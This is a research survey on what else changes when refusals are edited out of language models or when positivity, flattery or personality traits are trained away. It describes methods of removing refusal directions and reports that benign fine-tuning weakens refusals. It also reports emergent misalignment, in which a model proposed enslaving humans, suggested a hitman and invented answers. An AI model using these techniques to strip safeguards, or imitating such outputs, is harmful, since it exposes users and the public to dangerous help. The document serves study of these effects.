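Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. They tested the models before and after editing it out of the weights, using benchmarks for general knowledge (MMLU), science questions (ARC) and grade-school math (GSM8K), as well as TruthfulQA. For the largest model in each of five series, the first three scores rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five, by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

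Later work found larger drops. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, removed the direction while the models ran, which Arditi and colleagues had shown to be equivalent to editing the weights. TruthfulQA scores fell in all seven models, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Removing a direction trained to leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged instead reduced the loss by about 40% on average but did not eliminate it in any model. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, measured drops of 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. Wollschläger and colleagues had found a drop of 4.4 points for the same Qwen model, so the size of the drop depends on the edit as well as the model.

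*Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026), which uses a different kind of edit, is the one exception. It reports that the edited model's TruthfulQA score stayed comparable to the unmodified model's, as did its scores on MMLU, ARC and GSM8K.

TruthfulQA is a test of common misconceptions, with questions such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In the usual multiple-choice version, the score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers rather than false ones such as "you will get arthritis". A drop of five points means that this share fell by five percentage points on average. It doesn't mean five more false statements per hundred, because the model doesn't write answers in this version.

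### Many edited versions of one model

Most studies test one or two edits per model, too few to show much about how side effects vary across a candidate pool. Abliterlitics, an open-source project that runs the same tests on edited models people have uploaded, has published two larger comparisons. *Gemma 4 12B Unified* covers 12 edited versions of one Google model, and *Gemma 4 E4B* covers 23 versions of a smaller one. The versions are not a random sample from one search, since their makers used different methods and each uploaded a finished product.

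TruthfulQA scores fell in all 12 versions of the larger model, by 1.6 to 17.2 points, and in all 23 versions of the smaller one, by 0.3 to 15.7. The smallest drops may be noise, since two of the 23 versions have identical weights but differ by a full point on one test, and another nearly identical pair differs by up to 0.7. Only two of the 23 drops are smaller than a point.

The table shows six of the 23 versions, with changes in points from the original model. MMLU-Pro is a harder test of general knowledge. Abliterlitics measured KL divergence on the first token of replies to 100 harmless prompts.

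| Version | KL divergence | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal edit A | 0.001 | −2.1 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Refusal edit B | 0.015 | −6.6 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| Refusal edit C | 0.054 | −9.3 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Edit against refusals and hedging | 0.268 | −11.1 | −0.7 | +1.1 |
| Refusal edit D | 1.102 | −15.7 | −11.7 | −20.9 |
| Fine-tuned on another model's reasoning | 0.074 | −1.2 | −12.5 | −17.1 |

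In the first four rows, truthfulness falls steadily while knowledge and math barely change. A developer who checked only those two would see nothing wrong until the edit became very heavy.

KL divergence tracks the loss of truthfulness fairly well among edits of the same kind. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.83 across the 12 versions of the larger model and about 0.87 across the 19 versions of the smaller model that target refusals. Including the four versions that don't target refusals lowers the smaller model's correlation to 0.64. One of those four, an edit meant to stop the model from hedging, has a KL divergence of 0.296 but lost only 3.3 points on TruthfulQA. KL divergence measures how much the output changed, not how it changed, so how well it predicts a side effect depends on which kinds of edits are being compared.

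The same divergence can also accompany different losses in different models. At a divergence of about 0.05, one version of the larger model lost 1.6 points and one version of the smaller model lost 9.3. Figures published by the makers of edited models are even harder to compare. One maker reported 0.0006 for a version that Abliterlitics measured at 0.054, and another reported 0.119 for a version that Abliterlitics measured at 0.004. Different prompts and formulas probably explain most of these gaps.

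How closely truthfulness and general ability fall together also depends on the pool of edited models. The rank correlation between losses on TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro is 0.86 for the larger model but 0.47 for the 19 refusal edits of the smaller one. Several versions of the smaller model lost six or more points on TruthfulQA with no measurable loss on MMLU-Pro.

The smaller model's pool also allows a rough test of additivity, the weakest premise in applying breeding theory to models, because one uploader published an edit meant to remove refusals, another meant to reduce hedging, and a version that combines them.

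| Change from the original, points | Refusal edit | Hedging edit | Sum of the two | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −6.4 | −3.3 | −9.6 | −11.1 |
| Following instructions | −1.7 | −4.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 |
| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | −2.6 | −4.1 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | −2.5 | −2.9 | −5.4 | −3.6 |

The combined edit's side effects are close to the sum of the two separate edits' effects in the first three rows, but fall well short of it in the last. This is only one pair of edits, but it suggests that the sum is a usable first estimate of a combination's side effects.

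### Three explanations for the drop

A general loss of knowledge can't be the main cause of the drop on TruthfulQA, because scores on other knowledge tests don't also fall in lightly edited models. The fine-tuned version in the first table shows the reverse pattern, with a large loss of knowledge and math and almost none on TruthfulQA, so the two kinds of damage can occur separately. Lost knowledge probably adds to the drop in the most heavily altered versions, such as the one of the larger model that lost 17.2 points on TruthfulQA and 22.4 on MMLU-Pro.

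The drop might instead come from the questions TruthfulQA asks. Arditi and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that many are close to subjects that models refuse, in categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. The refusal direction is presumably more active on those questions than on a math problem, so removing it changes more of the model's computation there. The drop would then be real, but it would exaggerate how much less truthful the model had become on ordinary subjects.

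The scoring format is another possible source of error. TruthfulQA also has a version in which the model writes its own answer, and this score fell in all 23 versions of the smaller model, by 0.6 to 14.4 points. The benchmark counts declining to answer as truthful, so some of this loss may come from declining less often. The model can't decline in the multiple-choice version, but that score falls too, so neither format can be the whole explanation. The two scores don't measure quite the same thing, though, since the rank correlation between their losses is only about 0.45 across the 19 refusal edits.

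A third possibility is that the model still knows the facts but has become more likely to repeat popular falsehoods. Refusing a request and correcting a misconception both require the model not to go along with the user, and the two may share a mechanism. This explanation fits the results best, because it accounts for the steady knowledge scores and the drop in both formats, but the studies don't test it directly. A researcher could test it by asking about the same fact twice, once neutrally and once in a question that assumes the misconception. If only the answers to the second question got worse, the model would still know the fact. Including myths about harmless subjects, such as cooking, would show whether the problem is limited to sensitive ones.

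### Mathematics depends on the edit and the model

Young compared three abliteration methods on three models that had original scores available. One method ran an automated search over 50 trial edits, and the other two each made a single edit. The table shows the change in GSM8K score.

| Model | Original score | Automated search | First single-edit method | Second single-edit method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
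| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58 | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89 | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

MMLU and HellaSwag scores never changed by more than 1.6 points. Each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the changes in the table could be due to chance. The 18.81-point loss clearly isn't, and the 4.47-point loss probably isn't either.

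Young suggests that mathematical reasoning may overlap with refusal inside the model. But the other two methods left Yi's math scores almost unchanged, so if there is an overlap, some edits avoid it. Young doesn't report how much those methods reduced Yi's refusals, and they may have changed the model less.

The automated search never tested math, and the KL divergence it measured did not predict the loss of math ability. Mistral kept its math score with a divergence of 0.317, while Yi lost more than a quarter of its score with a lower divergence of 0.248. This is probably because the search measured divergence only at the first token of a reply, while solving a math problem takes many steps and an early error can make later steps wrong.

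These results come from single runs, and repeating the same search can produce quite different models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) repeated ten searches with a different random seed and found a run-to-run standard deviation of 9.2 points in refusal rate. Side effects may vary just as much, in which case another run on Yi could have produced a much smaller loss.

Some edited models lose points in math because they never reach an answer. The original Gemma 4 12B, which reasons at length before answering, failed to finish 7.6% of GSM8K problems. Four of the 12 edited versions failed to finish between 20% and 38%. One of them scored 15.1 points lower than the original overall but only 0.7 points lower on the problems it finished. Abliterlitics treats the score on finished problems as the model's true ability. This is too generous, because the problems a model fails to finish are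 probably harder than average. The distinction is still useful, because a developer might fix endless reasoning by changing a setting but couldn't restore a lost ability that way.

Other edits do not visibly reduce math performance. In Kabir and Tiganj's tests, GSM8K scores rose by 0.9 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. On the smaller Gemma model, 15 of the 23 versions beat the original.

### Stock calls with nothing to refuse

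Arditi and colleagues' preliminary experiments suggested that abliteration does not change a model's personality in conversation. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with a task unrelated to refusals. A model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a transcript of their debate, and predicted whether a stock would rise or fall. It also gave a time horizon, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence "confession" arguing against its own decision.

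Fafuła tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and an abliterated version of each on 60 Warsaw Stock Exchange stocks over 18 weeks. Each model made five sampled decisions per stock per week, for a total of 5,400, and none ever refused. Weekly stock movements are close to a coin flip, so a steady difference between an original model and its edited version reflects an inclination rather than better judgment.

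| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "up" calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Concessions ("although", "but") per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Length of confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |

The 95% confidence interval for the rise in optimism is 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. Fafuła calculated these intervals by resampling whole weeks, a cautious method because decisions made in the same week share the same news. The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, since the original and edited models received identical evidence. Both edited models were also more optimistic than their originals in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

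The edited Gemma predicted "up" more often than the original, but its forecasting skill did not improve. As one would expect, it did better than the original when large Polish stocks rose and worse when they fell.

Stated confidence moved in opposite directions. Gemma's average barely changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. But its decisions were no less consistent. When Fafuła sampled the same decision repeatedly, all four models gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. The edit also lengthened Qwen's time horizon. The original chose one week, the shortest option, about 95% of the time, and the edited version about 55%.

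Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data, and only the one about optimism held up as planned. The second, that the original models would more often state a confidence of 0.45 or less, failed because almost no decisions by any model were that low. With the 0.60 cutoff, which was chosen later, Gemma moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. The third was that the edited models would express less doubt. Fafuła labels this result exploratory because he had promised to fix the list of doubt words in advance but did so only afterward. The result depends on the list, since counting concessions as doubt turns Gemma's decrease into a small increase, though Qwen's decrease remains.

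The edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that formats messages before the model reads them, and this garbled the instructions. Fafuła found the problem by checking what text each model received, then discarded that run and repeated it with the original's template. An earlier pilot had compared two models compressed with different software and concluded that abliteration removes low-confidence answers. In the clean comparison, the edited Gemma gave more of them than the original. In Abliterlitics, seven of the 23 downloaded versions were missing some weights. Without such checks, comparisons of uploaded models may measure packaging errors rather than the effects of editing.

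The edit seems to have changed tendencies that have little to do with refusing, though the study doesn't establish how. Fafuła gives two reasons to doubt that the edit merely lifted a restraint on the models' answers. First, the original models never refused the task, so there was no refusal to remove. This reason is good but not conclusive, because safety training can make a model cautious without making it refuse, and the edit could have weakened that caution. Second, lifting a restraint should have made both model families sound more confident, and Gemma didn't. This reason rests on a very small change in Gemma's average, but even if that change were zero, a lifted restraint would not explain why one model became much more confident and the other did not.

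The results may also not apply widely. The task was in Polish and gave the model one role, and the optimism could be part of a general shift toward positive or agreeable answers. Fafuła compared each edited model only with its original. Without a control edit of the same size in a random direction, it is hard to separate the effects of removing refusals from the effects of changing the weights at all. Both edited models came from the same uploader, whose version of Gemma 4 12B had the second-highest KL divergence of the 12 and lost 14.3 points on TruthfulQA. These edits may therefore be rougher than most, although the uploader's version of the smaller Gemma was about average.

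### Shifts that recur and shifts that depend on the model

Kabir and Tiganj ran the same broad set of tests on two model families, which makes the families easier to compare. Higher scores are better on the first four tests. The last row shows how often the model accepted a question about something that doesn't exist and made up an answer.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 62.9 → 60.2 | 55.0 → 50.8 |
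| Everyday moral judgments (ETHICS) | 72.3 → 68.1 | 70.8 → 66.9 |
| Hate speech (ToxiGen) | 83.4 → 68.4 | 84.9 → 83.0 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | 77.2 → 79.8 | 64.1 → 62.1 |
| Invented answers (%) | 60.8 → 75.5 | 16.0 → 12.5 |

Editing out refusals lowered Qwen's ToxiGen score by 15 points and Llama's by only 1.9. Qwen2.5-7B also dropped sharply on ToxiGen when Hu, Minixhofer and Collier mixed a tenth of its base model back in, so Qwen's score may be sensitive to many kinds of change. Edited Qwen also became worse at judging whether a request was harmful when asked directly, while Llama stayed close to its original. The edit therefore affected Qwen's recognition of harm as well as its refusals.

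Qwen may have invented answers more often because different kinds of refusal share features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. Refusals on safety grounds were more similar to one another than to refusals over missing information or ability, but steering along any of the directions had much the same effect on behavior. The paper attributes this to some features being common to all the refusals and others being specific to each category. Removing refusals of harmful requests could therefore also weaken a model's tendency to decline questions it can't answer. This evidently didn't happen in Llama, whose rate of invented answers fell slightly.

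The best-supported shift is a drop in TruthfulQA scores, which four separate groups found across 15 models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi families. The size of the drop is much harder to predict, since versions of the same model lost anywhere from almost nothing to more than 15 points.

Greater optimism, fewer words of doubt and worse moral judgments each appeared in both model families tested, but each finding comes from a single study. If the direction of the shift were random, two families would still shift the same way half the time, so these results are weak evidence about a third family. The evidence is strongest for optimism because Fafuła predicted the direction of that shift in advance.

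Editing out refusals affects math scores, hate speech scores, invented answers and stated confidence differently depending on the model, and the effect on math scores also depends on the edit. A good result on one model therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on another, even when the same person edits both with the same method.

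## What shifts when positivity, flattery or caution is trained away

Abliteration removes refusals. To make a model less cheerful or flattering, hobbyists and researchers have instead fine-tuned it or added and subtracted task vectors. Fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's caution.

### Telling positivity, flattery, warmth and refusal apart

Suppose a writer asks a model to write a bleak ending for a story about a sailor lost at sea and to give its opinion of the story's opening line, which is a cliché. The table gives a typical reply for each behavior.

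| Behavior | What it is | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Forced positivity | Making the content more hopeful or moral than the user wants | "At dawn a sail appeared on the horizon, and he wept with joy." |
| Flattery (sycophancy) | Pleasing the user at the expense of honest judgment | "What a stunning first line. Don't change a word." |
| Warmth | A friendly manner that leaves the judgment intact | "You've put a lot into this. The first line is a cliché, though, so I'd cut it." |
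| Refusal | Declining the request | "I can't write a story in which someone drowns." |

The line between flattery and warmth is the hardest to draw. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) counts excessive flattery, approval-seeking and validation as sycophancy, but not ordinary courtesy. A search that scored positivity by counting cheerful words would penalize warm replies as well as flattering ones, and so would select for coldness.

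Positivity, flattery and caution don't have to change together. Fafuła tested two abliterated models, meaning models modified to remove refusals, and both became more optimistic about stocks. Removing refusals could therefore even make forced positivity worse.

### What makers of less positive models report

The best-known attempt to train positivity away may be SicariusSicariiStuff's *Negative_LLAMA_70B* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Its maker, a hobbyist, thought the original Llama was an exceptional assistant but predictable, dry and too positive. More than half of the training data came from books, and the rest was mostly machine-written text from which the maker had removed stock phrases.

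The maker says the new model's stories have "slightly darker undertones". For example, a character on a long journey gets sore legs, and a character in a role-play might hit a user who makes it angry. The model also rarely refuses, and the maker rates it 7 out of 10 for lack of censorship. The maker is "pretty sure" that the original is smarter, but there are no standard benchmark scores to check this because about fifteen attempts to submit the model to a public leaderboard failed.

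The maker was working on positivity and refusals at the same time, so the low refusal rate can't show whether one would have changed as a side effect of the other. The training data included a private set meant to allow total freedom in fiction, and Wikipedia articles on controversial topics that the maker chose partly to reduce censorship.

*Pernicious Prophecy 70B* is a merge of four Llama-3 models, including *Negative_LLAMA_70B*. Its makers then lightly fine-tuned it to "heal the merge" and address remaining problems with refusals and positivity. Apparently, including one model that was less positive hadn't fully fixed these problems. They also recommend telling the model to avoid purple prose and clichés, which suggests that the merge still had style problems.

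Nearly all the direct evidence on positivity comes from these impressions, in which people describe their own models. No controlled study seems to have reduced forced positivity and then measured what else changed. Controlled studies have examined related traits, such as agreeableness and flattery, so any conclusion about positivity has to be extrapolated from those.

### Subtracting a personality

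Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, made task vectors for the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists use to describe human personality. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times, once toward the high end and once toward the low end of each trait, with 10,000 sample dialogues each time. They call the ten resulting task vectors personality vectors. (Anthropic's similarly named *Persona vectors* are patterns in a model's activations, not its weights.)

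Each model answered interview-style questions from a standard personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters.

Adding the vectors worked well. The amount of a vector added correlated above 0.9 with the score on its trait, and going beyond full strength exaggerated the trait further. Instruction-following scores stayed stable up to double strength. Subtracting the vectors, the natural way to remove a trait, gave much stranger results.

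| Questionnaire score | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Low-trait vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

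Subtracting the low-agreeableness vector lowered the agreeableness score to 3.60. If effects were additive, it should have raised the score to the maximum of 5, because adding the same vector lowers it by 2.91 points. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting low-trait vectors increased the scores, but all five scores are below the original model's and are higher only than those after subtracting the high-trait vectors.

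A possible reason is that, after subtraction, models gave disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings", which would presumably get a low rating on any trait. All ten vectors came from training on human-sounding conversation and resembled one another (cosine similarities above 0.3), so subtracting any of them also removes some of the model's ability to talk like a person.

The published scores cover only the trait each vector was meant to change, so the effect of a subtraction on the other four traits is unknown. If the disclaimers are the cause, the other four scores probably fell as well. Ilharco and colleagues had more success subtracting a toxicity vector from GPT-2, but they checked for damage only with perplexity, which would hardly reflect a change like this one.

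To make a model less cheerful, it may work better to train a gloomy model and add its vector than to train a cheerful one and subtract its vector, but adding has its own risks. With the low-agreeableness vector at full strength, the model generated "I'm only interested in people who can help me achieve my goal." At double strength, it generated a threat to discard the reader like trash.

Combining vectors also made them harder to control. When Sun and colleagues added one vector for each of the five traits, the average correlation between the amount of a vector added and the score for its trait fell to about 0.58. Thinning the vectors with DARE before adding them raised it to 0.65.

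### Traits that combine almost independently

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Cartography*, got cleaner results with the same five traits. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small, removable sets of changes to a model's weights, for six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. Each adapter either amplified or suppressed one trait. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they tested most fully, each of the ten adapters changed its target trait the most but also changed at least one other.

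Subtraction worked for Baines and colleagues. On a test in which Gemma-3-27B becomes frustrated over impossible puzzles, subtracting the neuroticism amplifier had much the same effect as adding the neuroticism suppressor. The training method probably explains why Sun and colleagues got different results. They trained their models to imitate sample dialogues, while Baines and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid, both written by the same teacher model. Whatever the two answers share, such as a conversational tone, largely cancels out. As a result, each amplifier pointed away from its suppressor in weight space.

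Baines and colleagues also tested whether the effects of adapters add up. When they combined an adapter that suppresses conscientiousness with one that amplifies extraversion, each of those traits ended up close to where its adapter alone had put it. The other three traits were harder to predict, which suggests that a merge's side effects are harder to forecast from its ingredients than its intended effects are.

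Steering gave a tidier result in *PERSONA* (2026). Steering toward inventiveness and nervousness together produced scores of 87.9 and 44.8, almost the same as steering toward each alone (88.4 and 45.6). *PERSONA* also tracked carelessness, which correlates with these traits, and found that such side effects stayed below 20% of the main effect and added up when directions were combined. The test covered only one pair of targets and one side trait, and a side effect of up to 20% isn't negligible when the main effect is large.

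Personality changes also affected refusals. Baines and colleagues found that making Llama less agreeable made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their definition of agreeableness covers altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance, so reducing it may weaken a basis for refusing, even if it also makes the model more contrary.

Making the model more agreeable had the opposite effect. It complied with fewer jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests. Adding the conscientiousness amplifier as well kept most of the drop in jailbreak compliance with few extra refusals. Baines and colleagues could find this combination only because they measured both behaviors.

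They also trained a control adapter in the same way, but with instructions not to change any of the five traits. It still changed how often the model apologized for mistakes it hadn't made, by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. They then used statistics to look for traits specific to language models and found four: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. A similar problem appeared here, because adapters for more initiative and for less initiative both reduced epistemic caution. When a side effect appears whichever way the target trait moves, it must come at least partly from the training itself, though a researcher without a control would have attributed it to the trait.

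### Whether less flattery means more refusal

Flattering a user and helping with a harmful request are both ways of giving in to the user, so training a model to flatter less might also make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. Developers worried about misuse would welcome this side effect.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen3.5 base models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion weights. They first asked each model for a flattering and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests, such as one for feedback on a bad plan. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer.

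Next, they fine-tuned each model on 1,000 flattering answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they added the flattery feature to the activations throughout training. Because the added feature already pushes the model toward flattery, the weights need to learn less of it, so less flattery remains when the researchers remove the feature. The method adapts one from Anthropic's work on persona vectors.

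In the largest model, ordinary training on flattering answers led to flattery in 345 of 400 test replies. Adding the feature during training cut this to 131. Refusals of 296 harmful requests rose from 237 to 242, which is within the noise of a test this size. In the smallest model, flattery fell by 43 percentage points and refusals fell by 7.1 points. When Wang and colleagues reversed the feature, so that the models learned more flattery, refusals changed little.

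They then repeated the harmful requests with a few added sentences of emotional pressure, such as praising the model as the only assistant who really understands the user or saying that a refusal would feel like a betrayal. The table gives the percentage of requests each model refused without and with the pressure.

| Model size | Original | After flattery training | After flattery training with the feature added |
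|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 41.9, 65.2 | 41.9, 57.4 | 75.7, 75.0 |
| 9 billion | 87.2, 90.9 | 78.4, 65.5 | 76.7, 80.1 |
| 35 billion | 88.9, 91.9 | 80.4, 64.2 | 85.8, 90.5 |

The original models refused more often under pressure, perhaps because the pressure made the requests look more suspicious. Flattery training reversed this in the two larger models. Adding the feature during training restored most of the lost refusals, including 95% of them in the largest model.

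Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing flattery doesn't reliably strengthen refusals of plain requests but can help under pressure. The results support this, though they depend heavily on the strength of the added feature. In the smallest model, refusals of plain requests fell by 7.1 points at a strength of 5 and rose by 33.8 points at a strength of 10. Adding random features sometimes raised these refusals just as much, so some of the gains may be unrelated to flattery.

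The study also compares models that learned more or less flattery from the same training. It didn't test making a finished chat model blunter, which is what most users would want to do.

Flattery training lowered refusals by 8 to 28 points on coaxing prompts but by at most 9 points on plain prompts. A search for models that refuse less would therefore favor flattering candidates more if it counted refusals on coaxing prompts than if it used plain ones.

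### Ordinary fine-tuning and refusals

A model can refuse fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. They counted a version's refusals as weaker if its rate of complying with harmful requests was at least 10 percentage points higher than the original's. The table covers seven of the models, each trained with adapters three times on each dataset.

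| Training data | Content | Versions with weaker refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions and answers | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | General instructions and answers | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions and answers | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

The median rise in harmful compliance was 22 points for Alpaca and Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. All three GSM8K versions with weaker refusals came from one model, OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Instruction-style data therefore generally weaken refusals and exam-style data generally don't, but GSM8K on OLMo-2-13B is a clear exception.

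In an example from Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally declines to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery, but after the same amount of training on math problems, it still refused.

Training every weight weakened refusals more than training adapters did. For the two models that Cao and colleagues trained this way, harmful compliance rose from 0.7% and 3.1% to between 41% and 84%. In the adapter runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance had already risen by 9 of its eventual 22 percentage points after about 200 examples (25 of the 200 training steps). Even light fine-tuning to repair a merged model could therefore weaken its refusals.

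Three training runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds typically ended up within 5 points of one another in harmful compliance, but in one case the gap reached 26 points. In four of 40 combinations of model and dataset, some runs counted as weakening refusals and others didn't. Comparing a model before and after a single training run therefore can't show what the training data usually does. Someone could also find a model with fewer refusals by repeating the same training and keeping the most compliant result.

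Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activations from the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful and harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests.

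The change appeared later, at the last piece of formatting text before the model's answer. There, versions with weaker refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, while the others kept 87%. The harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, and those the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

The model evidently retains the information that a request is harmful, but that information has less effect on the answer. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the drift causes the compliance, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources, where the versions with weaker refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. These results are compatible with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that an abliterated Qwen model became worse at judging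 harm when asked, since a model can hold information that doesn't affect its answers.

This may also explain the low refusal rate of *Negative_LLAMA_70B*, whose training data included many assistant-style tasks. Such data could have weakened refusals even without the material meant to reduce censorship. Testing the effect of removing positivity would require a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary fiction and instructions, with several random seeds for each model. Otherwise, any loss of refusals could just be a result of fine-tuning a chat model.

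### When narrow training spreads widely

In one striking case of an unintended shift, training a model on a deliberately chosen flaw also made it worse in unrelated ways. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions. It proposed that AI should enslave humans and suggested a hitman to someone unhappy with their husband.

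On selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues' control models help to show what causes this effect. It did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause. The researchers suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers. Giving insecure code to someone who doesn't know about the flaw implies that the assistant is malicious, but giving it to someone who asked for it doesn't.

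For people who want fewer refusals, the most relevant control is a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It complied but didn't become broadly misaligned. That is reassuring about removing refusals by training, although a different dataset might imply a different kind of assistant. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless questions, so counting refusals would have missed the problem.

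Emergent misalignment can also come from training data that contains no code. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using examples from a model that had been told to be evil. They removed that instruction from the training data, but the sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. The models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to reply in the form of code. A developer who tests only with ordinary chat questions could therefore underestimate the misalignment.

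Stopping training early doesn't look like a solution. In an open Qwen coding model, the ability to write insecure code began to appear before the misalignment did, but both kept growing afterward.

### The features behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause by using a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after training on bad advice. The "toxic persona" feature, as they called it, was the one that best steered the original model toward misalignment. It responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, but also responds to jailbreaks that try to give the assistant a new character.

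Such a feature would be a shared mechanism that explains how the effects of narrow training can spread to other behaviors. A model learns to represent villains during pretraining. Making one of these representations more active is an easy way to produce bad advice, but it also brings out the villain's other habits.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the training also suppresses other features. The one that lost the most activity is normally strongest at the start of the assistant's replies and is associated with clear, practical explanations. Reactivating it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. However, suppressing helpful features like this one in the original model often caused little misalignment. OpenAI therefore treats the toxic features as driving misalignment and the helpful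 ones as protecting against it.

When OpenAI suppressed the assistant feature in GPT-4o, another model described the resulting answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". Writers who want livelier fiction might welcome that change, but it could also remove some of the protection. This is a guess based on one feature, and nobody has tested whether training for darker or more creative writing suppresses it.

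In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Misalignment training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models, and could return misaligned models almost to normal.

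Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activates the features responsible, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Hobbyists who want to remove positivity may well train on such fiction. Training on it wouldn't necessarily cause misalignment, and Betley and colleagues' results suggest that context matters. A villain written at a user's request is a sign of a good writer more than a bad assistant. Still, anyone who trains on dark fiction should test the model's advice as well as its stories.

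### When training spreads too little

Training can also have narrower effects than its developers hope. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several ways of stopping older Claude models from misbehaving in a test built on fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score, but separate audits showed no such improvement. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas generalized much better and nearly eliminated its misbehavior on the test. Training on documents that explained how Claude should act, and why, also helped.

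Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

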